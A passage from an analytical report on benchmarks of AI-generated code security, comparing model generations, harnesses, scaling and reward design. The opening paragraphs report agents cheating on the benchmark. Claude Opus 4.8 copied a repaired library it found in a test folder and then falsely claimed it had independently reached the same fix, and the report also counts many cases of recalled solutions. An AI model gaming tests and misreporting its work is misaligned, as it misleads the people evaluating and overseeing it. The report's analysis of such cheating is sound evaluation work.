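Agents also found existing solutions in the files available to them. In a task from Mako, a library for generating web pages, Claude Opus 4.8 found a repaired copy of the library in a folder the project used for testing. It copied the code exactly and wrote that the repaired copy confirmed what it had already worked out independently. Compagna found no sign of that earlier work in the record of the model's actions.

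By June the League had confirmed 182 cases of cheating, 137 of which were recall from training. Removing them changed some scores a great deal. Opus 4.8's joint rate in Claude Code fell from an initial 23.5% to 14.5%, although some of that drop came from a correction to the scoring. The old method had counted how many tests failed without checking which ones. In a task from the image library Pillow, it allowed for three failures, so it counted an agent's patch with two failures as secure, even though one of them was the task's only security test.

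For three of the models Compagna gives scores with the remembered solutions counted and with them removed:

| Model in Claude Code | Functional and joint, counted | Functional and joint, removed | Gap, counted | Gap, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 77.1% and 31.8% | 60.3% and 19.6% | 45.3 | 40.7 |
| Opus 5 | 92.2% and 46.4% | 73.7% and 32.4% | 45.8 | 41.3 |
| Fable 5.1 | 93.9% and 41.3% | 87.2% and 37.4% | 52.6 | 49.8 |

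Opus 5 has the best joint rate if remembered solutions count, and Fable 5.1 has the best if they are excluded. The second ranking is more informative about whether models can write secure code that nobody has written before, but it depends on catching the cheating. A model that rewrites a remembered repair leaves fewer traces, and in September the League began examining the order of an agent's edits to find such cases. Better detection may lower the scores of later models relative to earlier ones.

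Removing remembered solutions also narrows the gap in every row, by about 3 to 5 points, and can never widen it. The League counts a remembered solution as a failure on both measures. If the solution was working and secure, both rates fall by the same amount and the gap stays the same. If it was working but insecure, which can happen when a model remembers part of a repair and gets the rest wrong, only the functional rate falls and the gap shrinks. So the more a model remembers, the more its gap can shrink without its code becoming any safer.

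Some SusVibes tests are unfair in the opposite direction because they require details from the official repair that an agent could hardly guess, such as the exact wording of a complicated error message. Secure code with a different message would fail, which would make the gap look wider than it is. The League leaves these tasks out of its scores. It reported 156 working patches for Fable 5.1 and a functional rate of 87.2%, so about 179 of the 200 tasks counted. It still runs the other 21 or so because an agent that passes one has probably seen the answer.

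### How much of Fable 5.2's smaller gap is real

Fable 5.2 had memorized far more than Fable 5.1. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the League removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions, whereas Fable 5.1 had 17 confirmed cases of cheating in September. Fable 5.2 didn't get worse at security, since both models had a joint rate of 36.9% by November, when the League's figure for Fable 5.1 was slightly below the original 37.4%. The gap narrowed almost entirely because Fable 5.2's functional rate was 22 points lower than Fable 5.1's in September.

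The removals are enough to explain the newer model's much lower score for working code. A real decline that large would be odd. If the League still scored 179 tasks, 64.8% is 116 working solutions and 36.9% is 66 that were also secure, which leaves 50 that worked but were insecure. The 116 working solutions and the 63 removed ones add up to 179, the entire set.

A fairer calculation leaves out the tasks on which the model remembered the repair, instead of marking them as failures. Up to 21 of the 63 solutions may belong to the trap tasks, which don't count anyway. So the League failed Fable 5.2 for remembering on somewhere between 42 and 63 of the scored tasks, and between 116 and 137 tasks remain. The rates then become:

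```
functional: 116/137 to 116/116  =  85% to 100%
joint:       66/137 to  66/116  =  48% to  57%
gap:         50/137 to  50/116  =  36 to 43 points
```

The same calculation gives a gap of about 53 to 55 points for Fable 5.1, which had far fewer remembered solutions. By this calculation, the gap narrowed by 10 to 18 points between the two models, compared with 22 points in the published scores. The scoring therefore accounts for up to about half of the apparent narrowing.

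The rest may be real progress, or the remaining tasks may have been easier to solve securely. A model is more likely to remember repairs that many people have copied or discussed, and those tasks may not be as hard as the others. Comparing the two models only on tasks that neither remembered would settle the question. Endor Labs has already been wary of its raw scores in another case. In *Sonnet 5 vs Fable 5*, Compagna (2026) warned that two confounding factors distort a simple comparison of functional and joint rates, and used other measures for those two models.

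### Why the benchmarks disagree about the level

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a joint rate of 34% on BaxBench, while its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a joint rate of 10.5% on SusVibes in the harness where it scored highest for function. The benchmarks set different tasks, so the lower rate doesn't mean Anthropic's models got worse. For BaxBench, a model writes a small application and can see all of its code. For SusVibes, it has to add code to a project with hundreds of files, where the safe way of doing something may depend on a file it hasn't read.

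How researchers choose the tasks probably matters more. Vero and colleagues picked applications that offered some opportunity for a security mistake, whereas Zhao and colleagues picked features for which a competent programmer had already made one that got past any review the project had.

Neither benchmark, therefore, estimates how often ordinary AI-written code is vulnerable, and neither did the 40% figure for Copilot. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 feature requests contain a trap like those in SusVibes, and that an agent whose code always works writes vulnerable code for 60% of those 20. Then 12 of the 1,000 features, or 1.2%, would be vulnerable. On a benchmark made up only of the 20 traps, 60% of the agent's working code would be insecure. The figure of 20 is invented, but the same calculation applies to any other number. A company that quoted the 60% as the flaw rate of its own software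 would be badly wrong unless all its work resembled the traps.

SusVibes can also make code look safer than it is, because it checks each solution only for the vulnerability that the human programmer introduced. It uses fewer than four security tests per solution on average. BaxBench tries several kinds of attack on each application, so it is less prone to this problem.

Opus 4.5 avoided the traps in 8.4% of the League's tasks and Fable 5.1 in 37.4%, without any help from remembered fixes that the League could detect. Because both models were given the same tasks, this shows an improvement in handling such problems, however common they are in developers' work. But Fable 5.1 still wrote working code with a known vulnerability in half of the tasks.

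## Whether newer and larger models write safer code

A change in an agent's score on the Agent Security League may come from the model, the harness or a fix the model has memorized. CWEval, the benchmark that Peng and colleagues ran on three sizes of Llama, uses no harness. The model writes one function at a time, with no project to search and no way to run its code. Two research groups have used CWEval to compare successive versions of models in the same family. Both found that a gap between functionality and security remains, but they disagree on how much it has narrowed. Neither group set out to isolate the effect of size, though their published numbers allow a rough estimate.

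### How CWEval tests a function

A CWEval task is an unfinished source file that gives a function's name and inputs, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries it may use. The model writes the rest. The task always involves something risky, such as unpacking an archive or checking a signature, but the comment doesn't mention security. CWEval also has prompts that ask for secure code, which Santos de Moura and colleagues left out to see what developers get from ordinary prompts.

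Functional and attack tests then run on the result. The tasks are in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. There are only 119 tasks for 31 types of weakness, so several types have just one or two. One task changes the overall gap by only 0.84 points, so the totals are fairly stable, but a single function can take a model's score on a particular weakness from perfect to zero.

The tasks and their secure solutions are public, and newer models may have trained on them, which could make progress look larger than it was. Such training can't explain why the newest models still fail some of the same tasks.

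### An improvement described as marginal

Cannavale and colleagues tested four successive versions each of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama, released between April 2024 and December 2025. They collected ten solutions to each task from each of the 12 models, 14,280 programs in all. With ten attempts per task, the gap between functionality and security in the last version was 10 points for GPT, 17.7 for Claude Sonnet and 25.2 for Llama.

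Their summary describes the improvement in GPT and Claude as statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance) but marginal in practice, at about −0.05, or 5 percentage points. Yet their results include much larger changes. Each figure below is the estimated change in the gap since the family's first version, in percentage points.

| Family | Second version | Third version | Fourth version |
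|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (4 Turbo, 4o, 4.1, 5.2) | −4.7 | −14.4 | −21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.7, 4, 4.5) | −4.4 | −5.9 | −12.9 |
| Llama (3, 3.1, 3.3, 4 Scout) | −2.1 (not significant) | +3.7 (not significant) | −1.9 (not significant) |

The summary's figure of 5 points matches the early upgrades, such as GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, which Cannavale and colleagues use as their worked example. But each figure in a row measures the change from the same first version, so the last column shows the total change. The gap had narrowed by more than four times the summary's figure by GPT-5.2, and by more than twice that figure by Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

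Santos de Moura and colleagues give the same study's single-attempt gaps as 36.0 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 14.4 for GPT-5.2. The difference of 21.6 points matches the table, so the changes listed there evidently refer to single attempts, whereas the final gaps of 10, 17.7 and 25.2 points are based on ten attempts. GPT's single-attempt gap therefore shrank by 60% in 20 months. That is hard to call marginal, although about one in seven GPT-5.2 programs still worked but failed the security test.

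"Smarter, but not safer" fairly describes Llama, whose gap did not change significantly at any version, but it understates the improvement in the other two families.

### Seven families with the gap still open

Santos de Moura and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October 2026. They tested seven model families. Two are proprietary (OpenAI and Google), and five are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the models' parameters (Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax). They included three successive flagships from each family, plus smaller "compact" models where the company offered them. They collected 100 solutions to each task from each of the 32 models, for a total of 380,800 programs.

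They measured the gap with one attempt per task and with 50. Every family's newest flagship had a significantly narrower gap than its first on at least one measure, but none closed it. OpenAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax narrowed it on both. Google did so only with 50 attempts, and Qwen and Moonshot only with one.

"At least one measure" is a lenient criterion because each family has two chances to meet it. But 11 of the 14 comparisons between a first and a newest flagship were significant, far more than chance would produce. Six remain significant after correcting for 14 tests (p below about 0.0036), and these come from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax. The evidence for Google, Qwen and Moonshot is weaker.

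When models get one attempt, the gap between functionality and security in the newest flagships ranges from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap for OpenAI's models started at 30 points, roughly in line with the 36 that the earlier study found for an older model. Most of the improvement came with GPT-5, whose gap was about 20 points narrower than GPT-4o's. GPT-5.6 Sol, released 11 months later, did not narrow it further.

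Google ended with the widest gap between its functional and joint pass rates because both had risen by about the same amount, but its code was much safer than before. The published figures imply that the joint pass rate with one attempt rose from about 38% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to about 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of working solutions that were insecure fell from about 45% to 30%.

Testing more model families also overturned one of the earlier conclusions. Cannavale and colleagues found that proprietary models improved while open-weight ones stagnated, but Llama was the only open-weight family they tested. In the later study, DeepSeek, which is also open-weight, narrowed its gap by 16 points with 50 attempts, slightly more than OpenAI did. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is proprietary, had about the same single-attempt gap as Llama 4 Scout (28 points against 29.6). Whether a model is open-weight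 is therefore a poor predictor of how secure its code will be.

Progress also wasn't steady. With 50 attempts, the middle versions of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot all had significantly wider gaps than the first versions, which a study of only the oldest and newest versions would have missed. Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest that these models lost the ability to write any secure solution to some tasks, even though their first answers were about as secure as before.

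### Two weaknesses that hardly change

Two weaknesses stayed near the maximum in almost every model in both studies: log injection (CWE-117), the forged log entry described earlier, and HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), a closely related mistake in web servers.

A server's reply to a browser begins with headers, lines of information about the page that follows. A line break ends each header, and an empty line ends the group. If a program copies a visitor's text into a header without removing line breaks, the visitor can end that header early and add others, or write the page itself. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that models carefully checked the type of the header's value but then used it without removing line breaks.

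OpenAI was the only real exception. More than half of GPT-5's working solutions for response splitting were secure, but OpenAI's next version lost part of that gain. In the other study, GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off wrote insecure code in 98% of its working solutions for response splitting and in all of those for log injection.

These two weaknesses may account for most of the remaining gap in the best models. CWEval tests both in all five languages, so at least ten of its 119 tasks concern them. A model that always wrote working but insecure code for those ten tasks would have a gap of 8.4 points from those tasks alone. GPT-5.2's gap with ten attempts was 10 points. If its solutions to these tasks all worked but were insecure, the other tasks accounted for at most about 1.6 points of that gap.

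Models did improve on other weaknesses. Every family in the larger study got better at avoiding server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address it shouldn't. On cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which a visitor's text runs as code in someone else's browser, OpenAI's flagship cut its failure rate to zero. DeepSeek and MiniMax also cut theirs sharply, but Qwen still failed every time.

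Path traversal (CWE-22) lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, for example through a crafted filename in an archive. Cannavale and colleagues report that this flaw appeared in all of GPT-4 Turbo's working code and 18% of GPT-5.2's, though their chart of the same results puts GPT-5.2 at zero. The share fell from 99% to 44% across Claude Sonnet versions and was at or near 100% for every Llama version.

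### New mistakes in newer models

Some weaknesses became more common in code from newer models. An out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) happens when a program reads past the end of a piece of data, which may reveal whatever is stored next to it. In Cannavale and colleagues' tests, this flaw appeared in none of the working solutions from GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, but in 90% of those from GPT-4.1 and all of those from GPT-5.2. For Claude Sonnet, the rate rose from zero in versions 3.5 and 3.7 to 100% in versions 4 and 4.5. The researchers attribute the increase to more elaborate code, since newer models attempt optimisations in C and C++ that older ones did not.

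OpenAI's newest models also did worse than earlier ones on out-of-bounds reads in the larger study. This makes it less likely that the regression is due to chance in sampling, but both studies use the same tasks, and only one or two of those may test for this weakness. That is too little evidence to conclude that newer models are generally worse at handling memory.

Integer overflow (CWE-190) occurs when a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it and turns into a different number. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never made this mistake, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the highest rate of it among the newest models from each family. Eval injection, the flaw in BaxBench's calculator, had almost disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro but returned in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

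The clearest regression concerns uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400), where a small request makes a program do an enormous amount of work. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek all became worse at this for the same reason. One of the tasks involves searching a text for something the user supplies. Older models wrote a plain text search, along these lines:

```python
def contains(text, pattern):
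    return pattern in text
```

The newest ones treated the user's words as a regular expression, which is a compact notation for describing patterns in text:

```python
def contains(text, pattern):
    return re.search(pattern, text) is not None
```

Both functions find the word "error" in a message. The second can also find more general patterns, such as any date or phone number, but some patterns make it try a huge number of combinations. Given the pattern `(a+)+$` and a text of 30 a's followed by an exclamation mark, Python tries hundreds of millions of ways to divide up the a's before it reports no match. Each further "a" roughly doubles the work, so a slightly longer request can tie up a server for hours.

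The newer function is arguably more capable, but what it adds makes it insecure. Better programming therefore doesn't always bring better security. This example doesn't show that the two usually conflict, since most weaknesses in the study became less common over the same period.

A single upgrade can make a developer's code less safe even when the model family is improving overall. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's newest compact model in the study, wrote less secure code than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined closely, and did much worse on at least four.

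### The same weakness in another language

The programming language often mattered as much as the model. Santos de Moura and colleagues pooled results from all 32 models and found that, on one task, 73% of the working Go solutions failed to verify a digital signature properly (CWE-347), compared with 71% in C and 4% in Python.

The insecure versions checked the signature but let the sender choose the algorithm. Python's library requires the programmer to name the algorithm before reading a signed token, so nearly every Python solution named a safe one.

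The difference was even larger for reading YAML data. A program that loads this data unsafely can run instructions an attacker has hidden in it (CWE-502). About 80% of working Python solutions were vulnerable, compared with none in JavaScript, where the library is safe by default. The Python task came with an unsafe loader imported, and models mostly used it. About one solution in five called the safe loader instead, and all of those were secure.

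C had the highest failure rate in 27 of the 32 models and improved least in four of the seven families. Escaping a visitor's name before it goes into a web page takes a single call in Python or Go, but a C programmer has to write the function, and models usually didn't write one. Every working C solution from Gemini 3.7 Flash was open to cross-site scripting, although Google's Flash models had almost eliminated the flaw in Go and Python.

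Cannavale and colleagues concluded that the programming language made little difference, because the gap changed similarly over time in all five. Their averages did not show these differences between individual weaknesses.

### Newer versions of the same size

Most of these comparisons mix a model's age with its size. The two can be partly separated in the open-weight families, because their developers publish parameter counts and some upgrades left the size unchanged. The table uses estimates by Santos de Moura and colleagues of how much the gap changed, in percentage points, from each family's first flagship. A negative number means the gap narrowed, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

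| Versions compared | Parameters (billions) | Change, one attempt | Change, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.2 | 671, unchanged | −1.1 | −11.4* |
| GLM 4.5 and 4.7 (Z.ai) | 355, unchanged | −1.4 | +4.2* |
| MiniMax M2.1 and M2.5 | 230, unchanged | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 (Moonshot) | 1,000, unchanged | +0.5 | +3.6* |
| Kimi K2 and K2.7 Code | 1,000, unchanged | −3.7* | not significant |
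| Qwen 3 and Qwen 3 Coder | 235 to 480 | +0.5 | +7.4* |
| Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 | 235 to 397 | −5.0* | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 and V4 Pro | 671 to 1,600 | −9.4* | −16.0* |
| GLM 4.5 and 5.2 | 355 to 744 | −4.6* | −7.7* |
| MiniMax M2.1 and M3 | 230 to 428 | −5.6* | −8.5* |

Santos de Moura and colleagues cite the first row as evidence that the gap doesn't depend only on model size. With 50 attempts, DeepSeek's gap shrank by 11.4 points in a year without any increase in parameters, so something else must have caused the change, such as different training data or post-training.

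The rest of the table supports scaling more than that one example does. The single-attempt gap narrowed by about 1 point on average where model size stayed the same and by about 5 points where it grew. Four of the five changes with increased size were significant.

The larger models also tend to be the newest. Four of the five same-size comparisons involve a family's middle version, and four of the five comparisons where size increased involve its latest. Extra months of work on data and post-training, rather than size, could therefore explain the pattern.

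Two rows help separate the effect of age from that of size. Kimi K2.7 Code was newer than Kimi K2 but no larger, and its single-attempt gap was narrower. Qwen 3 Coder, a middle version, had twice as many parameters as Qwen 3, but its gap was no narrower. Both cases suggest that age matters more than size. But two models are weak evidence, and both are coding specialists, so their training changed in other ways too.

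### Large and small models from the same generation

Comparing a flagship model with its compact counterpart removes most of the difference in age. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 11 such pairs, each with one attempt and with 50, for a total of 22 comparisons. The two models' gaps did not differ significantly in 13 of these, and the compact model had the wider gap in eight of the other nine. Because each pair is counted twice, this is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be.

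The one exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, a compact model that had a narrower gap than the flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google released Flash six months after Pro, which may explain why it did better.

Google and OpenAI don't disclose the sizes of their models, so the difference in parameter count is known for only five pairs. In this table, a positive number means the smaller model had the wider gap.

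| Larger and smaller model | Parameters (billions) | Difference, one attempt | Difference, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 235 and 30 | +1.0 | +9.8* |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 480 and 30 | −2.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 397 and 27 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| GLM 4.7 and 4.7 Flash | 355 and 30 | +1.9 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash | 1,600 and 284 | +5.9* | +4.2 |

The smaller models had 6 to 16 times fewer parameters, but their gaps were only 1 or 2 points wider on average. By comparison, OpenAI's single-attempt gap narrowed by 17.5 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol.

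Total parameter count is an imperfect measure of size here because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed. The Qwen 3.5 flagship uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters at a time. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model may well do more computation per token, so the near-tie between them is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

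The original Qwen 3 pair is a cleaner test because Alibaba released both models on the same day, both reason before answering, and the flagship is about seven times larger in both total and active parameters. With one attempt, their gaps were nearly the same, but with 50, the smaller model's gap was almost 10 points wider. Given many attempts, the larger model could find a secure solution to more of the tasks it could solve, but that does little for a developer who accepts the first answer.

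On first answers, the larger Pro version of DeepSeek V4 also wrote more secure code than the Flash version, although Flash wrote almost as much working code.

V4 Flash was released 16 months after DeepSeek V3 and has fewer than half as many parameters. Combining the figures from the two tables shows that its gap was about 3.5 points smaller than V3's with one attempt and about 12 points smaller with 50. Going from Flash to the larger Pro narrowed the gap by another 5.9 points with one attempt and 4.2 with 50. Both the new generation and the extra size therefore seem to have helped in this family, though size made more difference with one attempt and the new generation made more with 50.

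GLM 4.7 Flash had almost the same gap as GLM 4.7, but only because it wrote less working code *and* less secure code.

These pairs could understate the effect of size. Companies often train small models partly on the output of larger ones, which would pass on some of the larger models' tendencies. A small model trained from scratch might do worse. The pairs are still far from showing that size is enough, because the largest model in the study, with 1.6 trillion parameters, also had a gap.

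### Veracode's series

Veracode's figures look much more pessimistic, partly because its test is very different. It has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four flaws: SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment, and Veracode's own static-analysis tool checks the code for that flaw.

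Besides security, Veracode checks only whether the code compiles, so its security pass rate counts code as secure even if it doesn't do what the comment asked. Veracode wrote in spring 2026 that the gap between code that works and code that works securely was widening, because the share of code that compiles had risen from about 50% to 95% since 2023 while the security pass rate had stayed between 45% and 55%. But code can compile and still give the wrong answer, so these two rates don't measure that gap.

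Static analysis adds some uncertainty. Santos de Moura and colleagues note that the detector in CyberSecEval, a 2023 benchmark from Meta, found only 79% of the insecure code that people had identified by hand. Veracode also sells code scanning, so it has a reason to emphasise bad results.

The average barely changed in a year, from 55% in Veracode's first report in July 2025 to 56% in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). In October 2026 it rose to 62%, which Veracode (2026) called the first meaningful gain since the series began. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

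Veracode's announcement compares that 73% with a "previous high" of 68%, which GPT-5.5 scored in July. But Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for GPT-5 in October 2025. The new record is therefore one point higher than the old one, a difference of less than one task out of 80. The best models had hardly improved in a year, and the average rose either because other models improved or because of which models were tested.

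The choice of models did change. Veracode tested 11 new models for the July report, six of which scored between 50% and 53%. The October edition covers 18, according to *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026). An average over a different group of models can rise even if no model family has become safer.

### What rose in October

The results for each flaw type don't explain the rise either. The next table combines Veracode's spring and July figures with the October figures that Vonk reports. The fifth row is the unweighted average for the four flaw types.

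| Security pass rate | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Average of the four | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Average that Veracode published | 55% | 56% | 62% |

Only the results for cross-site scripting clearly changed. Each flaw makes up a quarter of the tasks, so a 3-point rise in one of them adds less than 1 point to the overall average, too little to explain the published rise of 6 points.

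As Vonk points out, the October headline matches the leaderboard, where the 18 scores average 62.1%. But the breakdown by flaw doesn't match the headline. With equal numbers of tasks, the scores for the four flaws should average out to the headline figure, yet they fell 6 or 7 points short in the two earlier editions and almost 12 points short in October. Different weights or a different set of models could explain this. Until the figures can be reconciled, "6 points safer" describes the models on the October leaderboard and shouldn't be taken as the progress of any one of them.

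### Veracode's comparison by size

Veracode has fairly consistently found that model size makes little difference to code security. In July 2025, it reported that larger models did not do significantly better than smaller ones and called insecure code "a systemic issue rather than an LLM scaling problem". In July 2026, large models averaged 53%, while medium and small ones each averaged 51%. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) described this as "essentially no effect". By October there was a small difference, with Vonk reporting 55% for large models and 51% for small ones, a gap of about three tasks out of 80.

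All three July averages are below the overall average of 56%, which is impossible if they cover the same models and weight them equally. Veracode may have left out models whose sizes are secret, which would include OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the July leader. If so, the comparison excludes some of the models most likely to show a benefit from size. That may not fully explain the discrepancy, though, because Veracode's averages for coding specialists (51%) and general-purpose models (52%) are also below 56%.

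The models in each size group also come from different companies and have different training, so the comparison is a weaker test of scaling than the Qwen 3 pair. It is still good evidence that choosing a larger model does not guarantee safer code.

### Why the two benchmarks can both be right

OpenAI's gap fell by more than half on CWEval, while Veracode saw almost no progress across the field for a year. Much of the difference comes from which flaws each one tests. Half of Veracode's tasks concern cross-site scripting and log injection, the two flaws in its set that models handle worst. A model that passed every task on SQL injection and cryptography but failed all the others would score 50%, about where six of the eleven models stood in July. Progress on the many other weaknesses in CWEval, such as path traversal or request forgery, would not show up in Veracode's results.

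A model that failed every log injection task could score at most 75%, only 2 points above the October leaders. Assuming all tasks count equally, those leaders must have passed at least 46% of the tasks on the two hard flaws to reach 73%. They could have done that on cross-site scripting tasks alone, as OpenAI's flagships did on CWEval.

Better handling of log injection did not produce the October rise. The pass rate for log injection has stayed at 12% or 13% since the first report, and CWEval's attack tests show the same failure. The newest results are therefore consistent with the claim that models share a blind spot there. It may not be permanent, since GPT-5 secured more than half of its working solutions for response splitting, a flaw that is also fixed by removing line breaks.

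## The case that scale alone will not be enough

Most models still leave out the one line that prevents log injection, whatever their size or age. Sceptics about scale have an explanation that doesn't depend on the models being too weak to write that line. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. Models imitate their training code. Insecure habits are common in that code, and more of the same code doesn't change the proportions.
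2. Post-training rewards code for passing functional tests, which miss most vulnerabilities. It therefore does nothing for security and may even harm it.
3. Requests rarely mention security, so a model takes the shortest path that the prompt or the library offers, whether or not that path is secure.
4. More capable models write more general code, which gives attackers new openings.

The conclusion is that larger models will write more working code, but much of it will still be insecure.

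Cannavale and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. They attribute the flaws that persist to insecure habits in training code and the new flaws to more elaborate code, and they treat security as a separate objective that needs its own work. Veracode (2025) wrote that "simply scaling models or updating training data isn't enough". The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) traces insecure output to pretraining on public code. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, calls vulnerabilities a systematic failure of AI-assisted coding, although he mainly disputes the hope that AI checkers will catch them. Santos de Moura and colleagues supply much of the evidence for the last two premises but are less pessimistic, because every model family they followed became safer in absolute terms.

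### Insecure habits in the training code

*Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) reports the best available test of whether flawed training code causes flawed output. The researchers further trained two copies of DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on Python functions from public projects. One copy learned from all 4.4 million functions, and the other from those left after the researchers removed about 257,000 that contained syntax errors or that Semgrep, a static-analysis tool, had flagged for poor quality.

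Each copy then wrote the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the copy trained on all the data and 2.16% of those from the copy trained on the cleaned data. The two copies solved 51% and 50% of the HumanEval problems, so cleaning did not make the model worse at programming.

Most of those flags concern untidy or fragile code, not security. From the published breakdown by type, we can estimate that security problems fell by 45%, from about 5,000 to about 2,800, while all other problems fell by 71%. Security may have improved less because the cleaning affected only the last round of training. DeepSeek-Coder had already learned from 2 trillion tokens that Improta and colleagues could not clean, and it produced about 5,100 security problems on the same tasks before any extra training.

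The test is also partly circular, because Semgrep both cleaned the training code and graded the output. Any flaw that Semgrep has no rule for would have stayed in the training set and gone undetected in the results.

Evidence this direct is rare. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Generation and Training*, reviewed 114 papers and found ten that connect vulnerable training code with insecure output. They note that few studies of training data change one property of the data and hold everything else constant. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, tried to do this with two small models and five prompts, but most of the output was too broken to judge. The model trained on filtered code did clearly better only on a database lookup, and even that code needed corrections before it would run. Xia and Alalfi rightly call their support for the idea weak.

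Training code could be responsible for near-total failure on some flaws even though only about 1% of the functions in Improta and colleagues' training set had a security problem that Semgrep could find. How often a model that imitates its training code writes a flaw depends on the share of insecure code among functions that do the same job. Suppose that 1,000 functions in a collection of 100,000 unpack archives and that 900 of those do it unsafely. Less than 1% of the collection has this flaw, but a faithful imitator would write the unsafe version 90% of the time when asked to unpack an archive.

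Sampling can raise that figure further. Researchers usually set a "temperature", T, that controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the choice between the safe and unsafe versions came down to a single token, then at T = 0.8, the usual setting in both CWEval studies, the unsafe share would be:

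```
0.9^1.25 / (0.9^1.25 + 0.1^1.25) ≈ 0.94
```

If people write the unsafe version of a piece of code 90% of the time, training on ten times as much code written with the same habits would not change that share. A larger model would only estimate it more accurately, because the prediction error in the scaling law is lowest when a model writes the unsafe version exactly as often as people do.

This version of the premise also explains a result that contradicts a cruder version. SQL injection and weak cryptography are among the five most common security weaknesses in Improta and colleagues' training set, yet models avoid them better than the other two flaws Veracode tests. Secure database code is also common, and Veracode suggests that SQL results improved because more developers now use parameterised queries, which keep a user's text separate from the database command. By contrast, few programmers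 seem to remove line breaks from log messages, and even Django's developers overlooked this step. Veracode's claim that models learn secure and insecure patterns "equally well" can't be literally true, because its pass rates ranged from about 12% to more than 85% depending on the flaw.

Path traversal fits the same explanation. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) examined a vulnerable pattern found in many GitHub projects and asked popular chatbots for code that does the same job. Attacks succeeded against 76 of the 80 programs they wrote. But nobody has counted the safe and unsafe versions in a commercial model's training data, so the link between their proportions and the model's output remains an inference.

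The most serious objection is that a large model can learn to tell careful code from careless code and match the style of the prompt, rather than reproduce an average of its training data. Copilot did this when Pearce and colleagues added a few lines of good practice to the prompt. A larger model may be better at this, in which case scale would help even if the proportions of careful and careless code in the training data stayed the same. But it would help most when the prompt shows that security matters, and most prompts don't.

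Another objection comes from *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which compared Llama 2 with CodeLlama, Meta's version specialised for code. At 7 billion parameters, the security pass rate was 56% for Llama 2 and 68% for CodeLlama. This counts against the simple view that public code mainly teaches models bad habits, since extra training on code should then have lowered the rate. But CodeLlama was trained on a different mixture of data, not just more of the same. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised Llama 2's rate by 6 points and lowered CodeLlama's by 1.5 points. The rates also include programs that may not work, and the judge was a language model.

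### Rewards that treat both versions alike

In reinforcement learning for code, a model writes several solutions to the same task and software gives each a reward. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In a common method called GRPO, the size of the push depends on a solution's "advantage":

```
advantage ∝ reward − average reward of the group
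```

Suppose the task is to write the logging function, and the reward is 1 for passing the functional tests and 0 for failing. If every solution passes, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Some solutions may remove line breaks and others may not, but the model learns nothing from the difference.

The same reward can also favour insecure code. Suppose five of ten solutions are secure and five are insecure, and all pass except one secure solution. The average reward is 0.9. Each insecure solution has an advantage of +0.1, while the secure ones average −0.1, so training shifts the model towards insecure code. This could happen if the secure code were longer and therefore more likely to contain mistakes, or if a test expected a two-line message to reach the log unchanged.

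AI companies don't publish their rewards in enough detail to show how often either case arises in commercial training. A direct test would be to train a model on functional rewards alone and measure its gap before and after. In the closest published work, *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, but half of each reward came from functional tests and half from a security check. They measured the joint pass rate with tests not used in training.

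| Security half of the reward | Joint pass rate, 3 billion parameters | Joint pass rate, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| A model trained to score security | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Attacks on the running program | 49.3% | 68.7% |

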